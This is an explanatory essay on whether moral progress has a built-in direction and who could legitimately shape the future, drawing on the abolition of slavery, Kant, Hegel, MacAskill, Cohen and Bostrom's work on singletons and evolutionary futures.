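# Whether Moral Progress Has a Built-in Direction, and Who May Choose the Future for Everyone

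## What moral direction, a singleton and legitimacy mean

Moral beliefs and practices can change greatly over time. Two hundred years ago, slavery was central to the American economy, women could not vote, and millions of Chinese girls had bound feet. Many thinkers see a pattern in the changes since then and attribute it to history, evolution, argument or reflection acting on whoever happens to be alive. Others attribute the changes to luck or to the preferences of the winners. The dispute also raises the political question of what would give one government or small group the right to shape the future for everyone, if it ever gained that power.

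How much that matters depends on where moral change is going. If people with quite different values would all, given time and decent conditions, arrive at the correct values and act on them, it would matter little in the long run who was in control. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term future, argues that in this case even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing an excellent world, because the dictator too would work out what is valuable, come to want it and mostly bring it about. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this. If people would not all arrive at the same values, the dictator's values would shape what follows, and it would matter a great deal who the dictator is, or whether there is one.

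The supposition requires people to agree, to be right, and to care enough to act. If everyone came to hold the same bad values, it would also make little difference who was in control, but the outcome would be bad. Forethought adds that humanity might die out first, or that an early lock-in (a state in which some values or institutions stay fixed for an extremely long time) might rule out better futures before anyone had recognised them. Or nobody might be in control, and competition would determine the future. Looking only at the long run also ignores the people who have to live under the dictator in the meantime.

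### Moral progress

In the broad sense, moral progress is any moral improvement in what people believe, how they act or how their institutions work. A standard example is the fall in European murder rates, which have dropped roughly fiftyfold since about 1450. Norbert Elias and Steven Pinker attribute this mainly to states that wanted a monopoly on violence and markets that rewarded people for getting along with strangers. The fall counts as moral progress in the broad sense even if nobody became a better person, because far fewer people died by violence.

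In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell also recognise a narrower, "robust" sense of moral progress, in which the change must come about through people's moral capacities or improve them. These capacities are the abilities to use moral concepts, follow moral arguments, care about consistency and act from moral motives. The campaign against slavery qualifies because abolitionists won partly by persuading people with moral appeals, despite strong self-interested opposition. Economic motives may have helped too, but Buchanan and Powell require only that moral capacities play a significant part.

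A reformer's motives can therefore determine whether a reform counts as robust moral progress. In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to all free adult men in the lands Rome controlled. Some historians suspect that he wanted taxes, recruits and less unrest. If they are right, the edict was an improvement but not robust moral progress. New evidence that he cared about equality would change that verdict, even though the edict gave people the same rights either way.

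In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer argues that this distinction is largely artificial. When institutions reliably get people to behave better, that looks to him like a textbook case of moral progress, whatever the founders intended, and almost every real improvement depends partly on human effort. Even deaths from lightning have fallen because of weather forecasts and better medicine. The distinction still matters for direction, though, because good behaviour that rests only on incentives may last no longer than the incentives do. Cases can also move from one category to the other. Buchanan and Powell think many people have now internalised the rule against killing, so a decline in killing that began with kings and merchants has become partly a moral achievement.

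Most claims of progress are also local. People who call the end of slavery progress mean that this one change was good, which leaves open whether the world as a whole has improved. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, as Forethought points out, and by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. There may be no clear answer to whether gains in one place outweigh losses in another.

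### Destination, tendency and reflection

Someone who says that history has a moral direction may mean that it has a destination, an end state that humanity is bound to reach. Religious accounts of a last judgement take this form. So does a common reading of Marx (a false one, Sauer thinks) on which capitalism will collapse on its own. A destination need not be good or have any moral content. Heat death, which physics predicts for the universe, is an example.

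A more modest claim is that history has a tendency, meaning that some process makes improvements more likely than setbacks, or helps them last, without any assumed final state. Sauer himself holds this view. He denies that all societies must converge on a point of moral perfection, and claims only that certain mechanisms push societies toward the better more or less reliably. We can call a change progress without having an ideal in mind, because comparing two options doesn't require knowing the best one. Sauer borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that knowing the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world doesn't help us choose between a Picasso and a Dalí.

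Sauer complains that hardly anyone in this debate says how reliable a tendency has to be, whether better than even odds or 99 percent. A tendency can also stop. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that much of the past advance in biological and cultural evolution may have been luck, and that even if it was close to inevitable, nothing guarantees that it will continue.

A moral direction can also mean that people would reach a certain set of values if they reflected with accurate facts, sound reasoning and as much time as they needed. This could be true even if nobody ever reflected that way.

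These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true while the others are false. If surveillance technology made a permanent world tyranny inevitable, history would have a destination, but the centuries before it might show no trend, and people who reflected well might not agree on anything. If trade and schooling made societies a little gentler each decade, history would have a tendency, but one large war could undo it, and thoughtful people could still disagree forever about what the best society would be. Reflection could also lead everyone to the same conclusion without history moving toward it. For example, everyone who thought about eating meat for long enough might give it up, while in fact few people think about it for long, and meat-eating rises and falls with prices.

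Different claims about moral direction need different evidence. Falling murder rates are relevant to whether there is a tendency toward moral progress, but they don't show how history will end or what a Buddhist and a utilitarian would agree on after a thousand years of thought.

A built-in direction is a process that would carry moral change toward one outcome from many starting points, without anyone choosing that outcome. It would make it unimportant who steers, but it requires more than a tendency to improve. Forethought uses the evolution of flight to show how a blind process can hit a narrow target: only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for a creature with working wings, yet flight evolved more than once. A tendency to improve might not favor any one outcome. If every society improved in its own way, the world could end up in any of a great many better conditions, and whoever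 held power would have a large say in which. Sauer, however, thinks that most people will probably converge, in the long run, on something fairly similar to the compromise that some societies have already reached.

### Contingency, convergence and moral truth

Contingency is how much an outcome could have differed if particular events or people had been different. Forethought suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. They might be far more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. How contingent an outcome is depends heavily on how one describes it. For example, a single election may decide the year in which a country gives women the vote, even if the reform was coming anyway.

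Convergence means that people with different starting values arrive at the same moral views. This can happen without anyone learning anything. For example, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressured it intensely to stop, and in 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. It also matters how different the starting values are. Human beings might converge with one another because they share a psychology, while intelligent aliens or AIs reach different views. A bolder view is that any reasoning creature would reach the same moral views.

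The bolder view is easier to believe if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants. (Some philosophers use the term more loosely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realism requires only that moral claims are meant to state facts and that some of them succeed; only some versions add independence from human thought.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates independence with a diamond. The diamond is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that, but it is made of carbon whatever they believe. For a realist, cruelty is likewise wrong whatever anyone believes.

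Antirealists deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes. Some accept that there are moral facts but think they depend on those attitudes, as a price depends on what people will pay. Others think moral judgements don't state facts at all. A. J. Ayer thought that calling theft wrong amounts to saying "Stealing money!" in a disapproving tone of voice. Error theorists think moral judgements are meant to state facts but are never true, which is roughly what an atheist thinks of statements about God.

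Whether moral realism is true does not settle whether people's moral views will converge. If moral facts do not depend on what people think, everybody could be wrong about them. People could also discover them and not care, a possibility that Forethought takes seriously. If antirealism is true, creatures who want similar things could still agree, though Forethought doubts that they would agree very exactly. However, according to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, many philosophers hold that realism must be false if some moral disputes would persist even among rational, open-minded people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts.

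Talk of moral progress might not presuppose realism. In a book-length defense, Sauer combines antirealism with a belief that history leans toward the better. He rejects the worry that nobody could tell progress from backsliding without authoritative standards.

### Singletons

In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, a power that could choose for everyone. He borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. This agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The United Nations is far from being a singleton because it cannot tax people or redraw borders on its own authority. Even a true world government would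 not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach.

The definition does not specify what kind of agency a singleton is. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but a democratic world republic could be one too, with elected representatives who set its goals and citizens who are as varied and disagree as much as those of any liberal state.

Bostrom also describes a singleton without a government, which could form around a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check on one another, everyone else does better by joining, and the code spreads until it covers everyone. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton if it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. He also counts a world in which every advanced culture has come to hold basically the same values, so complete convergence would be one way for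 a singleton to form.

Singletons can be good, bad or neutral. All of them can solve problems of global coordination, such as arms races, and Bostrom has argued that humanity may need one for that reason. When one country among many goes wrong, its people can leave, rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to better-run countries as examples. The danger of a bad singleton is that these remedies would not work, because there would be no independent countries outside it.

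### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the right to rule or to decide for others, while power is the ability to get people to do what one wants, by threats and offers if necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* places de facto authority between the two. A government has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey, largely because many of them, or at least its officials, believe it is entitled to rule. The sociologist Max Weber called that belief "legitimacy", and many social scientists still do. Skilful propaganda could make a regime legitimate in Weber's sense, but the regime is legitimate in the moral sense only if the belief is correct.

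The right to rule can be limited to a justification for coercing people, or it can also include a claim to their obedience. An army that occupies a country during a just war may be justified in coercing the inhabitants, but they have no duty to obey and may be justified in trying to escape. People owe obedience to a government with the fullest right to rule because of who gives the order, rather than because the order is good. On this view, a group that seized control of the world to stop a catastrophe might have a case for seizing it but no claim to anyone's obedience afterwards.

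Legitimacy is also distinct from good results, although philosophers disagree about how distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts two views. For Philip Pettit, a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. Either can occur without the other, so even a perfectly just order can be imposed illegitimately. John Rawls agreed that legitimate institutions may be unjust, but thought that just ones are always legitimate. Philosophers also dispute whether legitimacy comes from consent, fair procedure or service to the people ruled.

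On Pettit's view, a dictator who finds the right values and builds an excellent world on them may still have had no right to build it. Proof that everyone would have reached those values anyway would not change that.

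## Whether history moves toward justice by itself, and what the end of slavery shows

Martin Luther King often said that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends toward justice. He adapted the line from Theodore Parker, a Massachusetts minister who preached against slavery in the 1850s, when more than three million Americans were slaves. On one reading, given in *Moral Explanations*, the line means that societies tend toward more just institutions because those institutions are just. If so, something must explain the tendency, since most of the people who made history wanted to get rich or win wars, and few had justice in mind.

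### Progress through conflict

Immanuel Kant thought that selfish people could build a just order without meaning to. He was impressed that the yearly number of marriages in a large country follows stable laws, even though marrying is a free choice and nobody can predict who will do it. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), he looked for a similar regularity in history, which seemed to him, close up, to be mostly folly and vanity.

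Kant found it in what he called "unsocial sociability". People want company, but they also want everything their own way, so they can't stand their neighbours and can't leave them either. Rivalry for rank and property overcomes their laziness and makes them develop talents that contented shepherds would never have discovered. It also makes life without law unbearable, so they eventually accept laws that limit everyone's freedom equally. Kant compared them to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they have to compete for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked.

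Kant thought the same thing would then happen between states. They fight, arm themselves for the next war and run up debts, until devastation and exhaustion drive them into a league of nations that they could have reasoned their way to at the start. Meanwhile the rivalry improves states internally. A ruler who stops people from earning a living in their own way damages commerce, which weakens the state against its rivals, so rulers who understand their own interests gradually allow more freedom. This process doesn't require anyone to be good and could start from almost any set of quarrelsome people, which makes it a serious candidate for a built-in direction.

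Kant was cautious about his own plan of history. He thought that people need a master to keep them from abusing their freedom, but that the master is also a human being who needs a master, and that this problem has no complete solution. He wrote that experience reveals "something, but very little" of history's path. According to *Kant's Fourth Proposition* (2009), he used "idea" in a technical sense, for a concept that guides inquiry. His plan was therefore something to try out on the historical record. He also hoped that believing in it might help bring it about.

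The founding of the League of Nations and the United Nations after the two world wars fits Kant's account fairly well. But people can only learn from a war they survive. Kant considered the possibility that human discord would destroy civilisation, but set it aside because he thought it unreasonable to see purpose in every part of nature and deny it to the whole. That argument has lost most of its force since Darwin, who explained how useful organs could arise without any purpose. The pressure on rulers to allow freedom comes from their rivals, and a singleton (a single power in control of the world) would have none. Kant conceded that even a union of states might let humanity's vitality "fall asleep".

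G. W. F. Hegel, writing a generation later, gave the leading role to the desire for recognition. In his best-known illustration, two people fight because each wants the other to acknowledge him, and the loser becomes the winner's slave. The victory disappoints the master because the only person who recognizes him is someone he does not respect. Only recognition between equals could satisfy both. Hegel saw world history as a growing awareness of freedom: people in ancient despotisms knew that one person was free, the Greeks and Romans knew that some were, and modern Europeans knew that all were.

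Francis Fukuyama revived this account in "The End of History?" (1989) and in the book that followed. He argued that liberal democracy might be the end point of political development because it recognises every citizen as an equal. He also argued that science and industry push countries toward it, a claim that survey researchers have since tested. He expected wars and upheavals to continue but thought the search for a better system had ended. But many people want others to recognise them as superior, as Fukuyama acknowledged, and if slaveholders were disappointed as this account supposes, they still kept slaves for thousands of years.

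### Three objections

Karl Popper thought such theories were dangerous as well as wrong. *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (Marcuse, 1959) reports that he dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no scientific method can predict this growth, since anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, and that there can be no theory of history comparable to physics.

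Popper's argument works well against a detailed forecast but less well against a tendency. Nobody in 1900 could have described antibiotics, but someone could sensibly have predicted that fewer people would die of infections. Knowledge also grows faster under some social conditions than others, and we may be able to predict something about those conditions. Sauer's claim of a mere tendency can therefore survive the argument, although a discovery that nobody can foresee might end the tendency.

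Isaiah Berlin objected that if events had to happen as they did, nobody could have acted otherwise, and it makes no sense to blame or praise anyone. He made this argument in *Historical Inevitability* (1954), which began as a lecture titled "History as an Alibi". Maar's *A Critical Commentary on Isaiah Berlin's Philosophy of History* adds that Berlin believed historians have to judge the past morally as well as record it, so most historical writing would need serious revision if praise and blame made no sense.

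Berlin's argument shows what we would have to give up if we believed in inevitability, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Many philosophers also think that people can be responsible for actions that had causes. And history can have a direction without anyone's choices being inevitable, as Kant's marriage statistics illustrate. An insurer can predict how many drivers will crash next year without denying that each of them could have braked. Still, belief in inevitability is a real danger as an excuse for inaction, because people who expect justice to come by itself may stop working for it.

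The historian Herbert Butterfield asked how anyone comes to see a direction in the past. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) used "whig history" to mean the habit of studying the past with constant reference to the present. The term comes from the Whigs, the English party of Parliament and Protestantism. Butterfield complained that this habit produces a story that ratifies or even glorifies the present.

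A historian who values religious liberty can easily make this error by sorting people of the sixteenth century into those who helped liberty along and those who got in its way. Martin Luther goes among the helpers, and a few quotations out of context make him sound modern. The historian can then draw a line of progress from Luther to the present, and may forget that he drew it himself. Short histories make this worse, because the writer has to leave things out and omits whatever seems to lead nowhere. In Butterfield's own account, religious liberty came out of a clash between Protestants and Catholics, and both sides might have hated the result.

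Butterfield objected to people who assume progress, arrange the facts to fit, and then claim that history has proved it. He did not deny that there is progress. Gottfried, a conservative historian of ideas, even finds a whiggish spirit in Butterfield, who treated religious liberty as something Whigs and Tories achieved together in spite of themselves. This resembles Kant's view that people build a lawful order by quarrelling. Butterfield's criticism of whig history undermines a popular kind of evidence that history has a moral direction, but it leaves open whether there is one.

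### The yardstick problem

Butterfield's complaint leads to a more general difficulty, which is that we judge the past by values we got from it. If history had produced different values, the people who held them would also find that history had been leading toward those values.

Suppose moral views wander at random. In a random walk, the typical distance between two points grows with the square root of the number of steps between them. Someone at the end of the walk will therefore find the views of 100 years ago about twice as far from his own as those of 25 years ago, and the views of 400 years ago about twice as far again. Humanity will seem to him to have been slowly approaching the truth, but anyone at any other point on the walk would have seen the same thing.

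Evidence favors one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. History seems to have moved toward our values. This appearance is very likely if history has a moral direction, and about as likely if it has none and people simply absorb the values around them, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about whether history has a moral direction.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that the world is converging on liberal values because they are true and people are gradually discovering them. In Slate Star Codex's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a character asks what Huemer would have thought in 1750. Western countries had by then spent three centuries acquiring colonies, so he might have concluded that history was tending toward colonialism and that it was therefore right. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the effective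 altruism movement, gave another example to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Will MacAskill*. If the Nazis had won the war, he said, people today would see ridding the world of Jews as moral progress and be glad of it.

People make the same mistake about the future. Vox asked 15 experts which present practices would be unthinkable in 50 years. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, pointed out that all but one assumed history would move toward the views they already held.

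Patel asked MacAskill whether we should expect our values to be mediocre if they are largely an accident. MacAskill agreed that we should start from that expectation, but he thinks we have done better than average, because we could easily have missed out on the abolition of slavery, feminism and democracy. However, he has to use modern values to make that judgment. He also denies that moral change is a random walk, because he thinks better arguments have some influence, though a weak one, on what people believe.

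*Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) recommends stating the criteria for progress first and then checking whether the world has met them, which guards against bending the facts to fit. If the criterion is that fewer people should die by violence, the fall in European murder rates is a real finding, because the rates could have risen instead. But this method doesn't settle which criteria to use. A Roman senator who measured progress by courage in battle and respect for the gods could apply it honestly and report a steep decline.

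A criterion is less open to this objection if the people affected already held it at the time. Slaves ran away from Roman estates and Caribbean plantations, so wanting to escape slavery does not depend on a modern education. Discomfort with slavery is also old. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that nearly every spiritual or moral system has described slavery, in one form or another, as against nature. We can therefore be more confident that the end of slavery was an improvement than we can be about most other changes, so it is a good test of whether improvements come by themselves.

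### Why Britain attacked a profitable trade

In 1787 a small group in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Until then, most Britons who thought about the trade had considered it a fixed part of how the world worked. Wyman-McCarthy recounts in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that within a few years Parliament was receiving large numbers of petitions and families were refusing to buy slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and for decades afterwards the British navy hunted other countries' slave ships. The Victorians took this as proof of national virtue.

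Eric Williams, who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and because, after American independence, free-market ideas were displacing the old protected colonial trade. If he was right, economic development had made slavery obsolete and the campaigners faced little resistance. That would support the view that moral progress has a built-in direction. Karl Marx had also treated slavery as a stage that advanced economies would outgrow.

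Historians began to challenge Williams's claim about profits in the 1970s. Seymour Drescher used trade figures to show that the slave colonies were becoming more important to Britain in the years before Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. He called his book *Econocide* because, on this evidence, abolition was close to economic suicide. Wyman-McCarthy reports that research from that decade found the Atlantic slave economy lucrative well into the nineteenth century, while Williams's point about free-market ideas held up better.

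The link between capitalism and slavery still has defenders. *What We Owe the Past*, a critique of MacAskill, objects that he dismisses Williams out of hand and cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against him, although Blackburn described his findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. A weaker economic explanation could be that slavery was profitable for the planters while Britain, with its new factories, was becoming rich enough to do without it. *The dynamics of moral progress* claims more broadly that changes in the social, economic and intellectual conditions in which people judge their society drive moral progress more than individual insight does. But a society that can afford a reform may still not carry it out.

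In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, Brown concentrates on the difference between thinking something is wrong and acting on it. Many people in the eighteenth century were horrified when they learned about the slave trade, but did nothing. Brown compares them with people today who know that meat production is cruel and eat meat anyway. He thinks people rarely act on their moral views, so a historian has to explain why some people in the eighteenth century suddenly did.

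His answer begins with the American Revolution. People in the British Empire had long kept something like a conspiracy of silence about slavery, because everyone except the slaves benefited from it. When the empire split, each side used slavery to embarrass the other. American patriots blamed British slave merchants, and the British blamed American planters. Little changed at first, but slavery had become a political question, and defeat left many Britons wondering what their empire was for.

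Several groups then found that opposing slavery served purposes they already had. Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable. The Quakers had no fixed theology, so they left more room for dissenters than most churches did. Some of those dissenters had made refusing to own slaves a test of being a proper Quaker. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, was 23 or 24 and hoped to make his name. Brown doesn't think this made any of them insincere, but he says that every abolitionist, with the possible exception of the Quaker Anthony Benezet, had some other aim that mattered at least as much. Abolitionists usually didn't ask slaves what they wanted, and most expected the slaves to keep working as before once slavery ended.

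New ideas mattered too, and Brown now gives them more weight than he did when he wrote the book. An old legal defence held that slaves were captives from just wars, whose masters had spared their lives. By the mid-eighteenth century many people regarded this as a convenient fiction. Strong feeling had also become respectable, which helped the campaigners when they printed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold.

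This history does not show that good arguments alone ended slavery. Rehren and Blunden, in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, even say that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Abolition is compatible with a more modest view of what arguments did, in which they made slavery hard to defend and a political crisis gave people a reason to stop defending it.

Even among the campaigners, most expected slavery to decline steadily on its own once the supply of new captives had stopped, but it didn't. They tried a register of slaves to catch smugglers, then rules to make slavery milder, and finally demanded emancipation when the planters refused to cooperate. Parliament passed the act abolishing slavery twenty-six years after the act abolishing the slave trade.

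### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

The claim that abolition could have come later is weaker than the claim that it might never have come. Brown believes that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, despite industrial machinery. He thinks that without the Revolution, any attempt by London to regulate slavery would have enraged the American colonists, who had rebelled against a Tea Act that lowered the duty on tea. But he says he is not calling abolition "unlikely or highly contingent". If Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, there might still have been a different movement, but Brown says nobody can know more than that.

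The twentieth century gives some support to his doubts about machinery. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both forced millions of people to work in industrial economies long after Europe had legally abolished slavery, so an advanced economy evidently does not make forced labour impossible.

MacAskill puts more weight on the contingency. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and abolition is his main example of people changing values for good. In passages that Schliesser (2022) quotes at length in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, MacAskill points out that slaves have resisted throughout history, so resistance alone cannot explain why a campaign succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s and not in any earlier slave society. He finds it surprising that people who benefited from slavery attacked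 it. He gives much of the credit to a small number of Quakers, above all Benjamin Lay, who saw slavery in Barbados and spent years staging protests to shame Quaker slave owners.

MacAskill contrasts this with technology. Norman Borlaug's high-yield crops fed an enormous number of people, but MacAskill told Patel that others would have developed similar crops soon afterwards. New technology brings such large advantages that many different societies would eventually develop it. Even if only one society in a thousand grew, it would come to make up almost the whole world economy. MacAskill sees no equally strong force behind moral change. He compares society to molten glass, which people can shape for a while before it sets.

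MacAskill's critics think his account focuses on the wrong people. Schliesser, a philosopher, complains that MacAskill singles out Lay but never mentions Toussaint Louverture or Abraham Lincoln, and that Haiti appears mostly in the endnotes. Schliesser cannot recall any mention of the American Civil War. He says MacAskill credits moral change with ending slavery, rather than revolution, war or payments to slave owners. MacAskill acknowledges that a full account would cover the resistance of slaves, but says he is looking only at the part that is hard to explain. *What We Owe the Past* adds that MacAskill leaves out Lay's politics, even though the biography he relies on presents Lay's attack on slavery as part of a wider rejection of the values of the marketplace.

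Haiti is at least one exception to Brown's remark that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. In 1791 the slaves of Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, rose against their masters, and by 1794 they had forced France to abolish slavery in its colonies. Napoleon restored it elsewhere and sent an army to retake the island, but the former slaves defeated it. They declared the independence of Haiti in 1804, three years before Britain gave up even the slave trade.

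The Haitian Revolution doesn't show that abolition was inevitable, though. Yellow fever killed much of Napoleon's army, and if fewer soldiers had caught it, the war might have gone the other way. In the United States, slavery ended only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, and the North could have lost it. These wars make the end of slavery look more dependent on chance. But Haiti does show that people whose motives had nothing to do with Quakers or the politics of the British Empire also put pressure on slavery.

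Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, thinks abolition would probably have happened eventually, even without the early abolitionists. In other movements, such as those for women's rights or animal rights, many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time, and he suspects that individual reformers bring change forward by decades. He adds that even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, which would be a magnificent achievement, 300 years is very short compared with the million years the book considers.

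These movements did not arise independently, however. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Lucretia Mott, who organised the first American women's rights convention, met at an antislavery congress in London. Worldwide agreement that slavery is wrong has the same problem as evidence of convergence. Every country has now outlawed slavery, but if Brown is even roughly right about British pressure, most of them did not reach that conclusion separately. Abolition may have happened only a few times and then spread, unlike flight, which evolved separately in unrelated animals.

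A delay of a few centuries in abolishing slavery could also matter more than Plant allows. It would matter little in the very long run if people always got another chance to change their minds, but it could matter a great deal if slavery were still normal when some government became able to fix its values permanently. The importance of abolition's timing therefore depends on whether such lock-in is possible, and when.

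### Whether injustice helps to undo itself

The political philosopher Joshua Cohen argues in *The arc of the moral universe* (1997) that slavery ended partly because it was unjust. On this view, its end was neither destined nor a matter of luck. The philosopher Michael Blake explains the reasoning in his review, *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays by Joshua Cohen* (2012). Slavery was unjust because it conflicted with the "material well-being, autonomy, and dignity" of slaves. That conflict gave slaves reasons to resist, which made slavery harder to maintain, and it gave other people moral reasons to oppose it.

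This explains why slave owners needed whips, patrols and laws against teaching slaves to read, while employers who pay decent wages do not. It also reduces the yardstick problem, because Cohen's argument depends on what slaves wanted at the time. But it cannot explain why slavery ended when it did. Slavery was just as unjust in 1500 BC, and Drescher called it "the perennial institution" because it lasted for thousands of years. Such steady pressure may need a crisis, such as the American Revolution, before it can end an institution. Once slavery has ended, the same pressure makes it harder to bring back.

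Philosophers dispute whether the injustice of slavery itself helped to end it. One could explain abolition without mentioning injustice, by saying that slaves hated slavery and fought it, and that many other people came to hate it too. Leiter (2009), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, complains that no one has shown that moral properties belong in the best explanation of anything. Luco (2019), in *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*, argues that objective moral facts are a plausible cause of changes such as abolition and democracy. Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, points out that this argument works only for realists who think moral facts can have effects, as some do. For realists who think moral facts have no effects, it would be a remarkable coincidence if history kept moving toward them.

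This dispute matters less to the question of direction than it seems to. If people regularly resist treatment that is in fact unjust, unjust institutions will be less stable than just ones, whether or not we count injustice as the cause.

Blake thinks that injustice destabilizes institutions less than Cohen claims, because people are good at persuading themselves that justice is on their side. He considers American economic inequality unjust, yet many poorer Americans vote against policies that would reduce it, and in a 2011 Gallup poll most Americans did not regard income inequality as morally troubling. Blake concludes that we can infer almost nothing about how long an institution will last from the fact that it is unjust.

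He also questions what it means for an institution to end. Slavery became illegal throughout the United States in 1865, but after federal troops withdrew from the South, the Jim Crow segregation laws brought back much of what had made slavery repugnant. Literary Hub's *Can We Really Claim That Civilization Is on the Steady Path* quotes a similar complaint from Malcolm X, who said in 1964 that if someone sticks a knife nine inches into your back and pulls it out six inches, that is not progress. On Cohen's account, an oppressor under pressure could abandon slavery for whichever remaining form of domination was easiest to maintain, and Jim Crow looks much like an example of this.

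Cohen's mechanism should work best where victims know they are being wronged and can impose losses on those responsible. Workers without a vote can strike, and a colonised people can refuse to pay taxes or take up arms. The mechanism should work less well where the harm is hard to see or the victims blame themselves. Where victims cannot protest at all, as with farm animals and future people, change depends on the moral objections of others. Those objections sometimes succeed. Many countries have laws against cruelty to children and animals, although neither group revolted to get them. But factory farming grew alongside the laws against animal cruelty, and Brown's meat-eaters already know what is wrong with it.

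The mechanism also depends on how hard it is to suppress resistance. Slave owners had to pay for guards and lived in fear of another revolution like Haiti's. If surveillance and policing became cheap enough, an equally unjust institution would face much less pressure from the people inside it and could last much longer.

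## Whether evolution and competition lead somewhere good

If injustice weakens institutions, as Cohen argues, competition should favour the less unjust ones. A broader version of this idea is that competition of every kind, between species, armies, firms or religions, weeds out bad things and leaves good ones. Bostrom calls this optimism the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. On this view, the past success of evolution, whether of genes, ideas or technologies, gives us good reason to expect it to keep leading in desirable directions.

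Evolution turned unconscious replicators into animals that can talk and do mathematics, and cultural change then gave billions of people longer lives and more knowledge. Bostrom argues that this progress doesn't guarantee a good future, because it may have been luck, and even if it was inevitable, it could still be followed by decline.

### What an unbroken record can show

Suppose life began on a million planets and died out on 99.9 percent of them (Bostrom's figure) before anyone evolved who could think about it. Observers would then exist on 1,000 planets, and all of them would look back on an unbroken history of success. If life were much hardier and died out on only 10 percent of the planets, observers would exist on 900,000 planets and would look back on the same kind of history. Any observer would therefore see an unbroken record under either hypothesis, so a person who gave the two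 hypotheses even odds before looking at the record should still give them even odds afterwards.

This calculation takes the observer's existence for granted, and philosophers disagree about whether we should. Some say you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist (the self-sampling assumption). Observers exist under both hypotheses, and all of them see success, so you learn nothing about which is true. Others say your existence is itself evidence that there are many observers (the self-indication assumption). If inhabited planets have similar populations, your existence then favours the hardier kind of life by 900 to 1. Critics object that this would let a philosopher choose between two theories of the universe without making any observations, just by picking the one with more people in it. Even under the self-indication assumption, your existence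 shows only that intelligent life was likely to arise, which leaves its future open.

The selection effect applies only to events that had to happen for us to exist. We could have existed without bats, so the repeated evolution of flight is fair evidence that wings evolve easily. Historians would also have been around to record a rise in European murder rates, so the fall is informative. The selection effect is therefore a weaker objection to the moral record of the last few centuries than to the record of the last four billion years, but the objection that a good trend can end applies equally to both.

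### Two futures without a catastrophe

Bostrom illustrates the second objection by imagining two futures in which there is no sudden catastrophe and life keeps getting more complex. Both involve uploading, a hypothetical technology that scans a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer.

In the first scenario, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers learn to separate the parts of a mind and connect parts from different minds, and the copies discover that hiring a skill is cheaper than having it. They stop doing their own arithmetic, then hire out their use of language, and finally pay specialised modules to make their decisions. A copy that insists on thinking for itself gradually loses business to the others. The result could be an immensely sophisticated economy in which nobody is conscious. We usually assume that a multinational company has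 no feelings beyond those of the people in it, and here there would be no such people. Bostrom fears great wealth with nobody to benefit from it, though he doesn't mind if minds run on silicon.

Minds might not be split into separately hired modules. An arithmetic module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case nothing smaller than a whole mind would be worth hiring. Bostrom grants this possibility but sees no reason to count on it, because the human mind's design may be best only for brains made of neurons. The scenario also assumes that efficient arrangements of modules would lack consciousness, and nobody knows whether they would.

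In the second future everyone stays conscious but does nothing except work. Humour, games, love and art helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but they might not help our successors. The fittest worker might be one who does dull, hard work without a break to improve some measure of output by a tiny amount.

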